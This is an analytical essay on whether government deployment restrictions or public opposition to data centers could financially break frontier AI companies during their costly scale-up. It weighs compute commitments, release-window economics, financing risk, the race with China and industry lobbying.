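# Whether regulators or public resistance could frustrate AI companies during their final scale-up phase

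## How frontier AI companies pay for their growth

Frontier AI companies build general-purpose AI models at or near the highest capability available at the time (frontier models) and sell access to them. OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, and Anthropic, which makes Claude, do little else. Google, Microsoft, Amazon and Meta build or host such models alongside older businesses. All of them spend well ahead of the income they expect from AI, securing chips, buildings and electricity years in advance. They count on mass deployment, meaning release to the public and businesses at large, to cover these costs later.

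One argument is that this timing makes the companies vulnerable, because a government or a hostile public could seriously damage them by delaying sales when their largest bills are due. The opposing argument is that governments would give way first, or that the companies could afford to wait. Judging between these arguments requires knowing where the companies get their money and which bills they must still pay when sales stop.

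### From investment to income and back

AI developers spend most of the money they raise from investors on computing capacity, which they usually rent from firms that own data centers, the large buildings that house and power the chips. Developers use some of that capacity for training, a long calculation that sets a new model's internal parameters. The finished model needs more computing each time somebody uses it, and customers pay for this use by subscription or by volume. Whatever revenue remains after the cost of serving customers goes toward the next model. That model costs more than the last one, so investors and lenders make up the difference.

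An AI company's losses can grow tenfold with each generation of models even if every model earns twice what it cost to train. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, shows this with an example that treats each model as a separate business, described in *AI Models as Standalone P&Ls* (Dubach, 2025). A model costs $100 million to train and brings in $200 million. If each generation costs ten times as much as the last, the company collects that $200 million while spending $1 billion on the next model, and it reports a loss of $800 million. One generation later, it collects $2 billion, spends $10 billion and loses $8 billion.

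*AI companies are already profitable in the way that matters*, a post on the forum LessWrong, makes the same point in units of computing. A company with a gross margin of 50% keeps half of its sales after paying to serve customers. It can therefore use half of its computers to serve customers, and the income will pay for the other half, which do research. This works as long as the company's total computing stays level. But if it will need three times as much computing next year, and wants to use as much for research this year as it will use to serve customers next year, research alone would take one and a half times all the computing it has today. Sales would not cover that, so the company would need outside money.

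It is less clear whether real models earn back what they cost. *Can AI companies become profitable*, by Epoch AI and the newsletter Exponential View, examined GPT-5, which OpenAI released in August 2025. OpenAI probably earned a decent gross margin from running the model, but marketing and staff costs took up most of it. After research and development costs, GPT-5 lost money over its life. Margins have since improved, at least at Anthropic. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* estimates that the company kept 85 cents of each dollar of sales after paying to run its models for customers in the first half of 2026, up from 12 cents a year earlier.

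According to the newsletter Obsolete, a company that makes money on its average customer can recover even very large fixed costs by growing, while one that loses money on each customer runs out of cash sooner as it grows. A high margin also makes delay expensive. If serving customers takes 15 cents of each dollar of revenue, losing a dollar of sales saves the company at most 15 cents and leaves it at least 85 cents worse off.

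Timing also matters because a company can charge a premium for a new model only during its release window, the period of usually some months before rivals match it. *Inside OpenAI's unit economics* likens frontier models to infrastructure that loses its value fast, and says Google's Gemini 3 Pro had arguably overtaken GPT-5 within three months. If rivals could still release their models, a three-month delay to one company's model could therefore use up most of its release window, whereas a maker of cement or aircraft would merely sell three months later. A rule that delayed every company equally would postpone the window for all of them, although Dubach notes that free, openly published models can also catch up with frontier models.

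Published revenue figures need some care because some are run rates, which scale recent revenue up to a year. The usual version, which The State of AI describes, multiplies the latest month's revenue by twelve. A company whose monthly sales rose evenly from $1 billion in January to $4 billion in December would end the year with a run rate of $48 billion, but it would have booked only $30 billion to pay that year's bills.

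### Costs that stop and costs that do not

Capital expenditure is spending on long-lived assets such as chips and data centers. The company spends the cash when it buys them, but its accounts spread the cost over their expected useful life. Alphabet, Google's parent, assumes six years for servers and networking equipment and seven to 40 years for data centers (figures reproduced in Fitzgerald, 2026, *Follow the CAPEX*). A company can therefore report a healthy profit while its cash runs down, so investors also watch free cash flow, which is the cash a business generates minus its capital expenditure.

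Companies that rent computing capacity have a different fixed cost, the compute commitment, which is a contract to pay for that capacity over several years, largely regardless of sales. *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute* (Kahn, 2026) reports that Anthropic owes much of its future cloud spending however little its customers use, while many of those customers can cut their usage or leave at short notice. Reuters estimated that Anthropic could not cancel, or would owe regardless of use, about 80% of its planned spending, according to IBTimes UK's *Anthropic's IPO Filing Reveals AI Computing Commitments Through 2045*. That estimate is based on an earlier, confidential version of the company's prospectus.

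| Cost | If sales stop |
|---|---|
| Fees to partners and resellers | End with the sales |
| Short-term computing capacity | Ends when the rental runs out |
| Long-term compute commitments and chip leases | Mostly continue |
| Debt | Interest and repayment continue |
| Chips and buildings the company owns | The cash has gone; the owner can look for another use or another tenant |
| Training the next model | The company can postpone it, at the risk of falling behind |

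If sales stopped, most of the cost of serving customers would stop too, because a model that nobody queries needs no computing, but the savings might not be immediate. Anthropic buys capacity 12 to 18 months ahead, Tom's Hardware reports, and its computing base did not change with demand in the period. The company would therefore keep paying for idle machines until contracts lapsed, or use the machines for research. Some contracts can be ended early. Anthropic can end its large agreement with SpaceXAI, the AI arm of Elon Musk's SpaceX, on 90 days' notice once initial periods expire in early 2027.

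Sarah Myers West of the AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the large technology firms, calls the business model "very cost-intensive up front, and very unproven" in its eventual profits. The high up-front cost is hard to dispute. Growing sales have weakened the claim that profits are unproven, though nobody has yet shown that sales will grow enough to cover the companies' spending commitments.

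### Three kinds of company

OpenAI and Anthropic depend on outside capital. OpenAI's 2025 accounts, which it has not filed publicly, reportedly showed $13.07 billion of revenue against $34 billion of costs, according to Cape Fear Advisors' *Anthropic, Adding It Up*. Anthropic has raised $141 billion and still holds $131 billion of it, according to the blogger Zvi's *Anthropic Files Its S-1*. It applied to sell shares to the public in its *Form S-1 Registration Statement*, dated October 26, 2026. Neither company has an older business to fall back on, so their protection is the cash they hold and investors' willingness to supply more.

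Alphabet, Microsoft, Amazon and Meta can fund AI from advertising, software, retail and cloud services (renting out computing power). As of October 30, 2026, the four planned capital expenditure of $720 billion to $740 billion for the year, according to Fitzgerald's tally of their guidance: about $220 billion at Amazon, $195 billion to $205 billion at Alphabet, $170 billion at Microsoft and $135 billion to $145 billion at Meta. *AI spending surge puts tech giants’ cash flow under scrutiny* (Chang, 2026) puts the total at nearly three times the level of two years ago. Most of this spending is for AI. Larger totals in the press often include other firms. For example, *Wall Street wipes $1 trillion from the stock market* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) gives a total of $828 billion that includes SpaceX.

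Profits from other businesses no longer comfortably cover this spending. In the first nine months of 2026, these four companies and Oracle spent $556.9 billion on capital projects and generated $542.9 billion in cash from operations, the first such shortfall since 2011, according to a Reuters analysis in Financial Express' *Nasdaq faces $2 trillion wipeout*. They have cut share buybacks by 83%, and some now seek outside money. Axios' *Anthropic IPO storylines to watch* (2026) reported in June that Google planned to raise $80 billion for its build-out. The four firms are still far from dependent on outside money, because they could restore their cash flow by building less. A developer with a decade of signed contracts has less freedom to do so.

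Companies that build data centers for others borrow or sell shares on the strength of contracts with future tenants. Oracle, an older software company that has moved into this business, builds for OpenAI and Meta, among others. According to IBTimes Australia's *Amazon, Google, Microsoft, Meta and Oracle*, Oracle reports $664 billion in contracted future revenue and plans to raise about $40 billion in debt and equity. Smaller specialists such as Nscale and Lambda supply Anthropic. A delay can hurt a builder that sells no AI products, because its lenders are relying on the tenant's ability to pay.

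Close to half of OpenAI's 2025 costs went to Microsoft, according to Cape Fear Advisors' reading of the accounts. Mint's *Anthropic’s IPO prospectus by the head-spinning numbers* points out that several of Anthropic's suppliers are also its investors, or will be after the share sale. These financial ties could spread the damage from a blocked release to firms that the restriction doesn't mention, but they also give rich suppliers a reason to keep a struggling customer in business.

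### The final scale-up phase, and what it would mean to frustrate it

The final scale-up phase is the period when an AI company makes its largest commitments of money and computing capacity, expecting mass-market sales to pay for them. No authority has fixed when this period begins or established that the present round of spending is the last, and the companies' plans suggest that it is not. Amazon and Alphabet both expect to spend more in 2027, and Fitzgerald thinks the four firms will probably spend a combined trillion dollars. Anthropic's November 10 filing lists $900.9 billion in purchase and lease obligations that run to 2045, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic’s $900.9 Billion Compute Commitments Stretch to 2045* (2026). Investors are less sure that the growth will continue. PYMNTS's *Big Tech Doubles Capital Spending as AI Buyers Look for a Payoff* reports that 52% of fund managers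 in a November 2026 Bank of America survey expected at least one of the largest data center operators to announce a cut in capital spending within six months.

Calling the phase "final" is therefore a forecast that people can check only afterwards. By the LessWrong post's reasoning, the phase would end when a company's stock of computing stopped growing quickly, because sales could then pay for research on their own. Amodei, whom Dubach quotes, has described a less favorable ending in which progress halts, the companies find that they overspent once, and the business returns to its earlier scale.

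To "frustrate" the companies in this phase can mean four different things, and evidence for one is often poor evidence for another.

- **Lower profit.** A company earns less than it planned but goes on expanding. Anthropic went from an operating profit of $974 million in the second quarter of 2026 to a loss of $567 million in the third, on higher revenue of $17.0 billion, because it bought costly short-term capacity, as Rijo (2026), in *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute*, reports. No regulator was involved.
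- **Slower growth.** Sales or construction fall behind plan, and the company may have to put off its next round of spending.
- **A failed company.** It cannot meet its obligations, and creditors or a buyer take over.
- **Slower AI progress.** The models themselves improve less quickly, across the field and not just at one firm.

AI development could continue even if a company that paid for it went bankrupt. In *The Commanding Heights*, Manidis and Roberts (2026) point out that Gutenberg went insolvent and that men who never built a locomotive made the great railroad fortunes. These examples don't prove that AI would follow the same pattern, but they show that a technology can outlive the firms that first paid for it. A bankrupt developer's chips would still work, and its researchers could take jobs elsewhere.

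### Where resistance can act

Resistance can affect this cycle of spending and income by interfering with model releases, data center construction, or people's and businesses' willingness to use the product. SpaceX warns investors in its prospectus, quoted in Axios' *How the AI backlash could cost investors*, that a belief that AI is disruptive could lead to government restrictions, bans on its use, or social unrest.

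A deployment restriction, meaning any official act that delays, limits or withdraws the release of a model, directly reduces the developer's income. The developer has already paid for training and its compute commitments continue, so it can offset little of the lost margin by cutting costs. The restriction need not affect internal deployment, meaning the company's own use of a model it has not released.

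Opposition to data centers takes effect earlier in the cycle, through refused permits, lawsuits or moratoriums (temporary official halts to permits or construction). Anthropic's prospectus lists permit delays and legal challenges among the risks to its power supply, according to UA.News' *Anthropic commits up to $567 billion for computing capacity*. The financial effect is more mixed here, because an AI company short of capacity has less to sell, but under some contracts it also doesn't pay for the missing capacity. Nscale, for example, charges Anthropic only for capacity that Nscale has delivered and Anthropic has accepted, according to Tom's Hardware. Under such a contract, the builder and its lenders bear much of the immediate cost of a stalled building.

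Customers can buy less without any official act, which makes their refusal the hardest of these pressures to foresee. There was little sign of it among large businesses in 2026. Between May and July, PYMNTS surveyed 180 senior technology executives at American companies with revenue of at least $1 billion, and none planned to cut their AI budget. *Why Big Tech earnings are a crucial report card* (Chittum, 2026) reports that Microsoft's finance chief, Amy Hood, told analysts in late October that demand still exceeded supply. A company with buyers waiting has some protection, because it can lose a few customers and sell the same capacity to others, but it has much less protection against a ban on selling the model to anyone.

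## The case that delay could break the business model

Dean W. Ball, a former White House adviser and the main drafter of the Trump administration's AI Action Plan, made this argument in an essay published on June 26, 2026, *35 thoughts on what has happened and what America should do*. Two weeks earlier, the US Commerce Department had forced Anthropic to withdraw its newest models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. The White House was now limiting OpenAI's GPT-5.6 to customers it had approved. Ball criticized both decisions and made two claims about the industry's finances, which Willison (2026), a programmer and blogger, quotes in full.

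Ball first claims that a company earns back a significant part of a frontier model's training cost during the release window, so each week that officials delay a release shortens the most profitable part of the model's life.

Ball also argues that the companies are building data centers on the assumption that they can sell almost everywhere in the world. Nobody, he writes, is building $100 billion data centers to serve "whatever 100 companies the US government will allow access". Rough arithmetic supports him. If the owner spread the $100 billion over six years, as Alphabet does with the cost of its servers, each of 100 customers would have to pay about $167 million a year to cover it, not counting electricity or staff.

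A government can cause either kind of damage without the other. A company allowed to release a model on time but only to Americans loses most of its market, while one that must wait six months to release it to everyone may miss its window. Cutting off foreign customers could also do harm that outlasts the restriction. In *Dean Ball, on Joining OpenAI*, an interview on The Cognitive Revolution podcast, Ball complains that officials imposed worldwide export controls on frontier models with about 90 minutes' notice. Foreign partners had already told him they feared the Americans would switch the models off in a dispute. Customers with that fear may choose another supplier even after access returns.

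Ball wrote that the current approach "will break the AI industry within three to six months", according to SmarterX's *The Government Says Its AI Testing Is Voluntary*. The forecast remains untested, because the administration lifted its controls on Anthropic's models on June 30 and had lifted the restrictions on GPT-5.6 by July 8, when Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported the change. Paul Roetzer, SmarterX's chief executive, goes further than Ball and says that either the government lets the companies sell their models or the industry crumbles. But the restrictions of June 2026 were a middle ground, since they applied to the newest models, left older ones on sale and lasted weeks.

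### Who makes the argument

Ball had a stake in the outcome. He was about to join OpenAI, where he would lead a new policy team from July 6, according to Outlook Business' *OpenAI Brings In Ex-Trump AI Advisor Dean Ball*. He said the essay gave his own views, and he has kept the right to write independently. He had also defended Anthropic, OpenAI's main competitor, calling the reported restriction on it "just baffling" in a comment that appears in Zvi's *American Government Takes Down Claude*. By SmarterX's account, he accepts that the catastrophic risks that worried the government are real, and he wants independent, government-certified auditors to check each company against its own safety plan. He still had a conflict of interest, which is a good reason to look for evidence from other people on how large the damage would be.

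Some of the industry's opponents see its dependence on others as an opportunity. The AI Now Institute, in a road map for campaigners, describes the contest over AI as one about power and urges people to organize against data centers. Community activism in the Netherlands and Chile led to a pause in construction, and the institute concludes that pressure on local government can curtail the build-out. It expects support from both parties because free-market and progressive groups have both attacked tax breaks for data center companies. Its case rests on harm to residents, such as pollution, demand for water and higher energy costs. The idea that slower building would also strain the companies' finances is closer to a remark by the institute's Sarah Myers West, who called their business model costly up front and unproven.

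Ball and the AI Now Institute describe different kinds of pressure, with different financial effects. A company that can't release its model still has to pay for machines that too few customers are using, whereas a company that can't get its data centers built lacks the machines to serve all its customers. The two pressures could even partly offset each other, because a company with a blocked release would lose less money if it had fewer machines to pay for. Ball's argument is therefore mainly about release, and success in stopping data centers would not by itself confirm it.

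### What a late release costs one company

A simple model shows what the release-window claim implies in numbers. It is only an illustration, and all of its inputs are assumptions.

Suppose a new model earns a premium, meaning profit above what it would earn as one of several equivalent products. The premium is highest on the planned release date, then shrinks by the same proportion every day because rivals improve their own models. After t days it is e^(−t/τ) of its starting level, where τ (tau) is the number of days the premium takes to fall to about 37% of that level.

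If the company releases on time, it collects the whole premium, which is the area under this curve and comes to τ days' worth of the starting premium. If it releases d days late, it collects only the part of the curve after day d, which comes to τ × e^(−d/τ). The share it loses is therefore:

1 − e^(−d/τ)

Take τ as 120 days, so that the premium halves about every 83 days. That is a guess, though it roughly fits the earlier example of Google's Gemini 3 Pro, which came out a little over three months after GPT-5 and arguably overtook it. A delay of 19 days then costs about 15% of the premium, and a delay of 180 days costs about 78%. Nineteen days is how long Anthropic's customers went without Fable 5 and Mythos 5, from June 12 to July 1, going by a notice that Willison reproduces. The result depends heavily on how quickly rivals catch up:

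| Delay | Premium lost if it halves every 42 days (τ = 60) | Every 83 days (τ = 120) | Every 166 days (τ = 240) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 19 days | 27% | 15% | 8% |
| 90 days | 78% | 53% | 31% |
| 180 days | 95% | 78% | 53% |

These percentages are shares of the premium, so the loss as a share of total profit would be smaller. If the premium made up half of a model's lifetime profit, losing 78% of it would cost the company 39% of that profit. The company can also keep selling its previous model while it waits. Slow adoption by customers doesn't change the percentages. If businesses take months to move to a new model, the company collects less of the premium, but the reduction is by the same factor whether the release is late or on time.

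The smooth curve may understate the effect of a long delay. The premium might instead hold steady for 120 days, then vanish when a rival releases an equal model. In that case, a 19-day delay would cost about 16% of the total premium, almost the same as before, but any delay longer than 120 days would cost all of it.

The formula may overstate the cost of short delays. It assigns the largest loss to the first week, nearly 6% of the premium, compared with a little over 3% for the tenth. In *White House Will Ad Hoc Decide Who Can Individually Access GPT-5.6*, the blogger Zvi considers the first few weeks of a government review mostly harmless, because a company has other work to do before a release and often rushes it. He thinks lost days should be counted only from when the company would otherwise have been ready, so a 19-day hold before launch might cost very little. This reasoning does not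 apply to Anthropic, whose models had already been on sale for three days when it suspended access.

A delay to one release also matters less than a delay to every release. Zvi points out that OpenAI would keep developing GPT-5.6's successor on the same schedule. If a review held up one model, the company could recover with the next or skip the late one. But if every OpenAI model had to wait 90 days while its rivals' models did not, the company would lose about half the premium on each and have to finance each new generation from the reduced income.

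### Delaying one company and delaying them all

If the government holds back every rival equally, the companies collect the premium late instead of losing it, but they still have to pay for computing capacity in the meantime. Suppose a company pays $3 billion a month for machines reserved for the new model's customers and can't use them for anything else. A six-month delay would cost it $18 billion. The bill would be larger if its commitments were still growing. Epoch AI's *The finances of AI*, updated in November 2026, puts the growth in Anthropic's spending on computing at fourfold a year. At that rate, the same delay would cost about $26 billion. Both figures are closer to an upper limit than to a forecast, because the company could use some of the machines for its older models or for research.

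If only one company is delayed, its competitors are still selling and may be short of machines, so it or its suppliers have a better chance of finding another user for its idle capacity. If the whole industry is delayed, every company has spare machines at once, and the builders and lenders behind them all come under strain. A delay aimed at one company could therefore ruin it and leave the industry much as it was, with a different leader, while an industry-wide delay would probably cost more in total and do less to change who is ahead.

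The leading company has the most to lose from being singled out, since it has the largest premium. *Concerning macrostrategic implications of Fable 5 export*, an Effective Altruism Forum post that claims little confidence in its analysis, says the controls hit Anthropic just as Fable 5 and Mythos 5 had put it clearly ahead. Axios notes that OpenAI also had to limit its most powerful new models that month. The Commerce Department barred foreigners from using Anthropic's, while OpenAI staggered its release under pressure from the administration.

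"Every rival" would also have to include companies that the US government doesn't control. Andrew Curran, a commentator whom Zvi quotes, put Chinese models about nine months behind American ones in June 2026. He expects slow American releases to let them close the gap, eventually giving users open models (which anyone can download and run) as good as the American ones. He thinks this would destroy the Western companies' business models. Zvi accepts the nine-month estimate but thinks that if approval takes two months, the remaining seven-month American lead in released models is still enough.

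Zvi has the stronger argument as long as the wait stays the same length. A constant two-month wait shortens the lead once, by two months, and further losses would require either longer waits or faster Chinese progress. But by his own figures, a six-month wait would leave a lead of only three months. Curran thinks Washington would restrict Chinese models before it let them overtake American ones. That would protect the companies' sales at home, but not the worldwide sales in Ball's market-size claim.

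The difference between selective and general delays may also explain why Ball can oppose these restrictions and still support slower development. He signed a letter in favor of "pacing" frontier AI, and in a comment in Zvi's *The Pacing of the Frontier* he says he has in mind a temporary slowdown, to a rate of progress still much faster than today's. Each model would stay ahead for longer if all the companies developed models more slowly, whereas holding one company's finished model off the market would shorten its time in the lead.

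### Why a company is most exposed after it has spent the money

Economists use the term hold-up for the bargaining power that others gain over an investor who has already spent money and can't move it elsewhere. Suppose a factory costs $80 million to build and $10 million to run, and will bring in $100 million over its life. Before construction, the owner expects a profit of $10 million and would walk away if the town demanded more than that in extra fees. After construction, the owner can't recover the $80 million, so the town could demand up to $90 million, nine times as much, before the owner would do better to abandon the factory.

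The Harvard economist Raymond Vernon described a political version of this problem in his 1971 book *Sovereignty at Bay*, and called it the "obsolescing bargain". A government that wants a foreign company to open a mine has to offer generous terms, because the company can invest in another country instead. Once the mine is profitable, the company can't move it, and the risk that justified the generous terms has passed. The government can then ask for higher taxes or a share of the ownership.

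Applying this to AI companies is an inference, and the fit is loose. Vernon wrote about foreign investors, mainly in raw materials, while OpenAI and Anthropic deal largely with their own government. Chips are also easier to repurpose than a mine. And an AI company still has its next model to offer the government, while a mining company has already handed over most of what the government wanted from it.

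An AI developer is most vulnerable to delay during the final scale-up phase, when it has promised money for compute but has not yet earned it. Before it signs its compute commitments, it can respond to a threatened delay by signing for less. Once its sales cover its costs, it can build up reserves and wait. The vulnerable period may grow. Epoch AI's *Compute scaling will slow down due to increasing lead times* gives a best guess that each tenfold increase in the scale of computing adds about a year between deciding to build and having the machines. A company that has to commit money a year earlier must also predict what governments will allow a year further ahead.

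Hold-up normally involves a demand that the investor can meet. Zvi expects something like it in AI, with officials using control over access to frontier models as leverage on other matters. Ball complained of a different problem in June. In the version of his essay in the Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026), he writes that nobody, including the administration, knew what a company had to do to win approval. This may be worse for the company than an expensive demand, because it can't end the delay by complying if the government hasn't said what it wants.

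### How fear of delay could raise the cost of money

The companies need new capital for each generation of models, so if investors thought a restriction was likely, it could hurt them before any government imposed it.

A lender that wants an average return of 5% on a one-year loan to an AI company would charge 5% if repayment were certain. If it saw a 10% chance that a government would block the company's main release, and expected to get back only 60 cents per dollar lent in that case, it would have to charge 10% to earn the same average return. On $100 billion of debt, the difference would be $5 billion a year, even if the block never came. Shareholders would also pay less for each share, so the company would have to sell more of itself to raise the same sum.

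Unclear rules make this worse, because a lender that can't estimate the risk will probably assume a high one. The Economist's *Donald Trump's AI regime is opaque, unpredictable — and unsustainable* quotes Ball as saying that federal policy had gone from "implausibly libertarian to increasingly draconian and opaque" within weeks. Ball also worries about investors outside the AI companies. According to SmarterX, he argues that American plans for nuclear energy, natural gas and batteries depend on the electricity and equipment that AI companies are expected to buy. If it looked as though the companies could not legally sell their products, those plans would lose much of their justification.

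Public hostility could work through the same channel. InvestorPlace's *This Is How the AI Boom Ends* (2026), an investor newsletter, predicts that a populist backlash over household costs will end the boom, reaching full force around the 2028 presidential election. Its main example is Georgia Power, a utility that raised its rates six times in three years while the average monthly bill rose by half. This is evidence that customers have a grievance, but not that the grievance has made AI companies' borrowing more expensive.

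Even if borrowing costs rose, it would be hard to tell whether politics caused the increase. Alex Davis, who runs the investment firm Disruptive, expects a "significant financing crisis" in speculative data centers as soon as 2027 or 2028, according to Fortune (2025). He cites extreme spending and a mismatch between the firms that build data centers and those that will use them. A crisis in those years would fit his explanation and InvestorPlace's equally well. So far there is little sign that the restrictions of June 2026 drove investors away, since Anthropic applied to sell shares to the public four months later.

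### What has to be true

The argument depends on the premises below. The first five concern a blocked release, the next two concern public resistance, and the last matters only for the claim that AI progress itself would slow down.

1. A frontier model earns a large part of its lifetime profit in the months after release, and rivals outside the restriction keep advancing during the delay. If all rivals have to wait, the cost of idle capacity must be large enough to do the damage instead.
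2. The company can't make up the lost income from older models, approved customers or other businesses.
3. The delay lasts longer than the company's cash and the patience of its suppliers and investors.
4. Governments have the legal and practical means to stop a release, in enough of the world market to matter.
5. Governments keep the restriction in place once it starts to hurt the companies, their investors and the wider economy.
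6. Local opposition reduces the total computing capacity that the companies can get, and doesn't just move data centers to other places.
7. Public hostility makes people and businesses stop buying AI products, or makes politicians act against the companies, and it lasts long enough for investors to take it into account.
8. Research depends on income from sales, so that a company that can't sell its models also has to slow down their development.

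## The case that governments would not hold out against the companies

Ball's argument works only if governments keep a restriction in place after it starts to hurt. A skeptic can accept that officials have the power to stop a release but expect them to give way within weeks. A halt would annoy people who use AI, appear to help China, frighten investors and provoke an industry with plenty of money to spend on politics. These pressures increase as the companies grow, so the companies may be hardest to stop just when Ball thinks they are most exposed.

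### Dependence on AI

Barnett (2026), in *The Closing Window*, asks whether governments could still restrain AI development if they later came to think it too dangerous. He expects this to get harder as businesses, armies and households come to depend on AI, because the most noticeable harms of restraint will grow. He thinks the risks of continuing would probably outweigh those harms, but people would feel the harms immediately. Investors would add to the pressure against restraint, having paid for data centers on the assumption that models will keep improving. Many people may also like AI because it helps with medical research or gives them companionship, and companies can promise future benefits. Barnett classes this dependence as difficult to reverse, though he allows that job losses and misuse could turn the public against AI.

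He would prefer to stop the training of more powerful models while people keep using existing ones. States would ban training above a set amount of computation, move all large clusters of AI chips into data centers that inspectors can monitor, and check that rival states were doing the same. Stopping training is also easier than stopping use, since a model that takes 10,000 or 100,000 chips to train can run on a few. But exempting existing models assumes that none of them is catastrophically dangerous. And if states didn't trust the monitoring, they might have to switch the chips off, which would also end the economic benefits of using those models.

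This proposal answers much of the objection from users, because a hospital can't depend on a model that nobody has released. Officials should therefore find it easier to hold back a new model than to withdraw one that customers have built into their work.

The proposal does much less for investors. If existing models stay on sale, the companies keep their present income, but they signed their compute commitments expecting far more. A long freeze on new models could put the companies in financial trouble without harming most of the public. Officials could then hold out longer than if everyone suffered.

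### The race with China

If people in other countries were getting better models, users would have more reason to resent a freeze, and defense officials would have more reason to oppose it. According to the argument from rivalry, the most capable AI will give whichever country has it a military and economic advantage. On this view, China will continue even if the United States stops, so each month of American delay lets China catch up, and the officials responsible will be blamed. OpenAI used this argument in a March 2025 submission to the US government, where it warned that the Chinese Communist Party was "determined to overtake us by 2030".

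Abiri (2025), in *Mutually Assured Deregulation*, calls the resulting policy the "Regulation Sacrifice". A country puts off safety rules, reaches the most capable models first, and uses its lead to set the rules later. He argues that this policy depends on three false assumptions:

- **That a lead lasts.** The performance gap between American and Chinese systems shrank from 9% to 2% in thirteen months.
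- **That rules slow companies down.** In a pilot of a federal framework for managing AI risk, 67% of participants said it had streamlined their work. Financial technology firms that tested products under a regulator's supervision raised 15% more funding.
- **That winning the race makes a country safer.** Without safeguards, the same models give adversaries tools for disinformation and, later, for biological weapons.

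Abiri's evidence on the second point comes from voluntary guidance and supervised trials, which are very different from keeping a finished product off the market for months. As for his first point, if a lead lasts only months, a country gains little by giving up safety rules to get it, but a delay of a few months could also lose it. An official who believes in the race would probably see the shrinking gap as a reason to hurry. So even if Abiri is right about security, officials could still behave as the skeptic predicts.

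Barnett wants restraint but accepts that a state that slows down alone may fall behind. He writes that lasting restraint therefore requires each side to verify what the other is doing. The United States and the Soviet Union agreed to intrusive monitoring of their nuclear sites in the START treaties despite deep distrust. Barnett doubts that today's leaders would accept anything similar for AI, but thinks they might if they feared catastrophe.

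Fear of China can also lead governments to restrict the companies. In November 2026, members of both American parties pushed for tighter limits on chip exports (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026, *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*). One revised bill, the AI OVERWATCH Act, would permanently ban selling the most advanced chips to China or giving Chinese users remote access to them. Rivalry with China thus protects companies more when they develop models than when they sell abroad, and Ball's claim about market size depends on worldwide sales.

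### Investment and share prices

Builders, electricity suppliers, lenders and anyone with savings in the stock market would have reason to complain if a government stopped AI companies from selling new models. The skeptic expects officials to back down before the damage reaches all these groups.

An episode at Nvidia, the leading supplier of AI chips, gives this argument some support. Its chief executive, Jensen Huang, resigned on November 12, 2026, over a personal scandal that had raised security concerns. The company lost roughly $1 trillion in market value within days. President Trump and Vice President Vance pressed the board to take him back, and it had reinstated him by November 23. Lau and colleagues do not say that Trump and Vance intervened because the share price fell, and Huang was already close to Trump.

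The same loss did not stop the government from tightening its controls on Nvidia's market. On November 16, the Commerce Department issued a rule against Chinese developers renting restricted chips through data centers abroad. On November 23, it added Megaspeed, a major Nvidia customer in Singapore, and six other companies to its trade blacklist.

The industry also tells officials that restrictions would cost the government money. The Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA), a trade group, estimated in November 2025 that overriding state AI laws would leave the federal government about $600 billion better off through 2035, including about $561 billion in extra tax revenue from faster adoption of AI. The estimate depends on the group's own assumptions, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026). It also concerns state laws,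 not blocked releases, and spreads the gain over about ten years, so officials who passed it up would notice little in any one year.

Holding back every new model for a year could do as much economic damage as the skeptic says, though holding back one company's model would do far less. Ball also expects a long restriction to do enormous damage, but he and the skeptic disagree about whether the companies would run out of money before officials gave in. Timing favors the skeptic, because officials would probably come under pressure well before any large developer went bankrupt. Share prices can fall within hours of an announcement, while a company with cash in reserve can pay its bills for months.

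### Election spending

AI money was a force in the midterm elections of November 2026, but it did not all support the same side. Two networks of super PACs, which are committees that can spend unlimited sums on elections if they don't coordinate with candidates, spent more than $110 million between them. NDTV Profit's *AI Safety Advocates Make Gains After $110 Million Midterm Fight* gives these results, with two of Leading the Future's races still uncalled:

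| | Leading the Future | Public First |
|---|---|---|
| Aim | Light federal regulation | Stricter regulation |
| Backers include | Investor Marc Andreessen; OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman | Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei |
| Spending | At least $54 million | More than $63 million |
| Candidates for Congress | 48 | 17 |
| Winners | 41 | 10 |

Leading the Future won its best-known victory in June. It spent $8 million against Alex Bores, who wrote New York's AI law and was seeking the Democratic nomination for a House seat in Manhattan. Bores lost even though Public First spent $15 million to help him. But OpenAI employees objected so strongly that Brockman withdrew a planned second donation of $25 million.

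The network's 41 winners are weak evidence of its power, since many ran in safe seats. Shortly before the election, Sledge (2026) found in *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* that only 5% of the AI committees' direct spending had gone to contested general-election races. Stan (2026) reports in *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* that their biggest bet in the general election was on Darline Graham, a Republican senator. She lost in a state that Trump had won by 18 points. NDTV Profit puts the support for her at more than $4.1 million, while Miller, Dahlkamp and Wendler put it at $4.8 million in *Dems made Big Tech a foil*. Some winners were not loyal either. Leading the Future spent over $2 million on ads for Byron Donalds, now Florida's governor-elect, who then came out in favor of state AI rules that its donors oppose.

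Democrats, many of whom campaigned against technology companies, took both chambers of Congress. Alex Jacquez of Groundwork Collective, a progressive advocacy group, expects members to fear voters on this issue more than they fear the industry's money. But opponents of a law can block it more easily than supporters can pass it. Leading the Future's spokesman, Jesse Hunt, pointed out that AI regulation needs 60 votes in the Senate. Democrats will have 56, and Trump can veto whatever passes.

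These obstacles protect the companies from new laws, but the administration imposed the restrictions of June 2026 without a vote in Congress. A company facing such restrictions has to persuade the president, and private access may help it more than election ads. Lau and colleagues report that in December 2025, after months of lobbying by Huang, the administration agreed to let Nvidia sell its H200 chips to approved Chinese customers. This is a clear case of officials relaxing a costly restriction after lobbying, though it concerned chips and not AI models. By May 2026, the Commerce Department had approved nearly 880,000 Nvidia and AMD chips for Chinese buyers, but none had shipped.

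### Attempts to override state law

The industry has also sought pre-emption, in which federal law overrides state or local law, so that it would face one regulator instead of fifty. Congress has so far refused. On July 1, 2025, the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a ten-year ban on state AI laws from a budget bill. By November, Republican lawmakers were trying again (Quinlan, 2025, *GOP lawmakers try again to preempt state enforcement of AI laws*).

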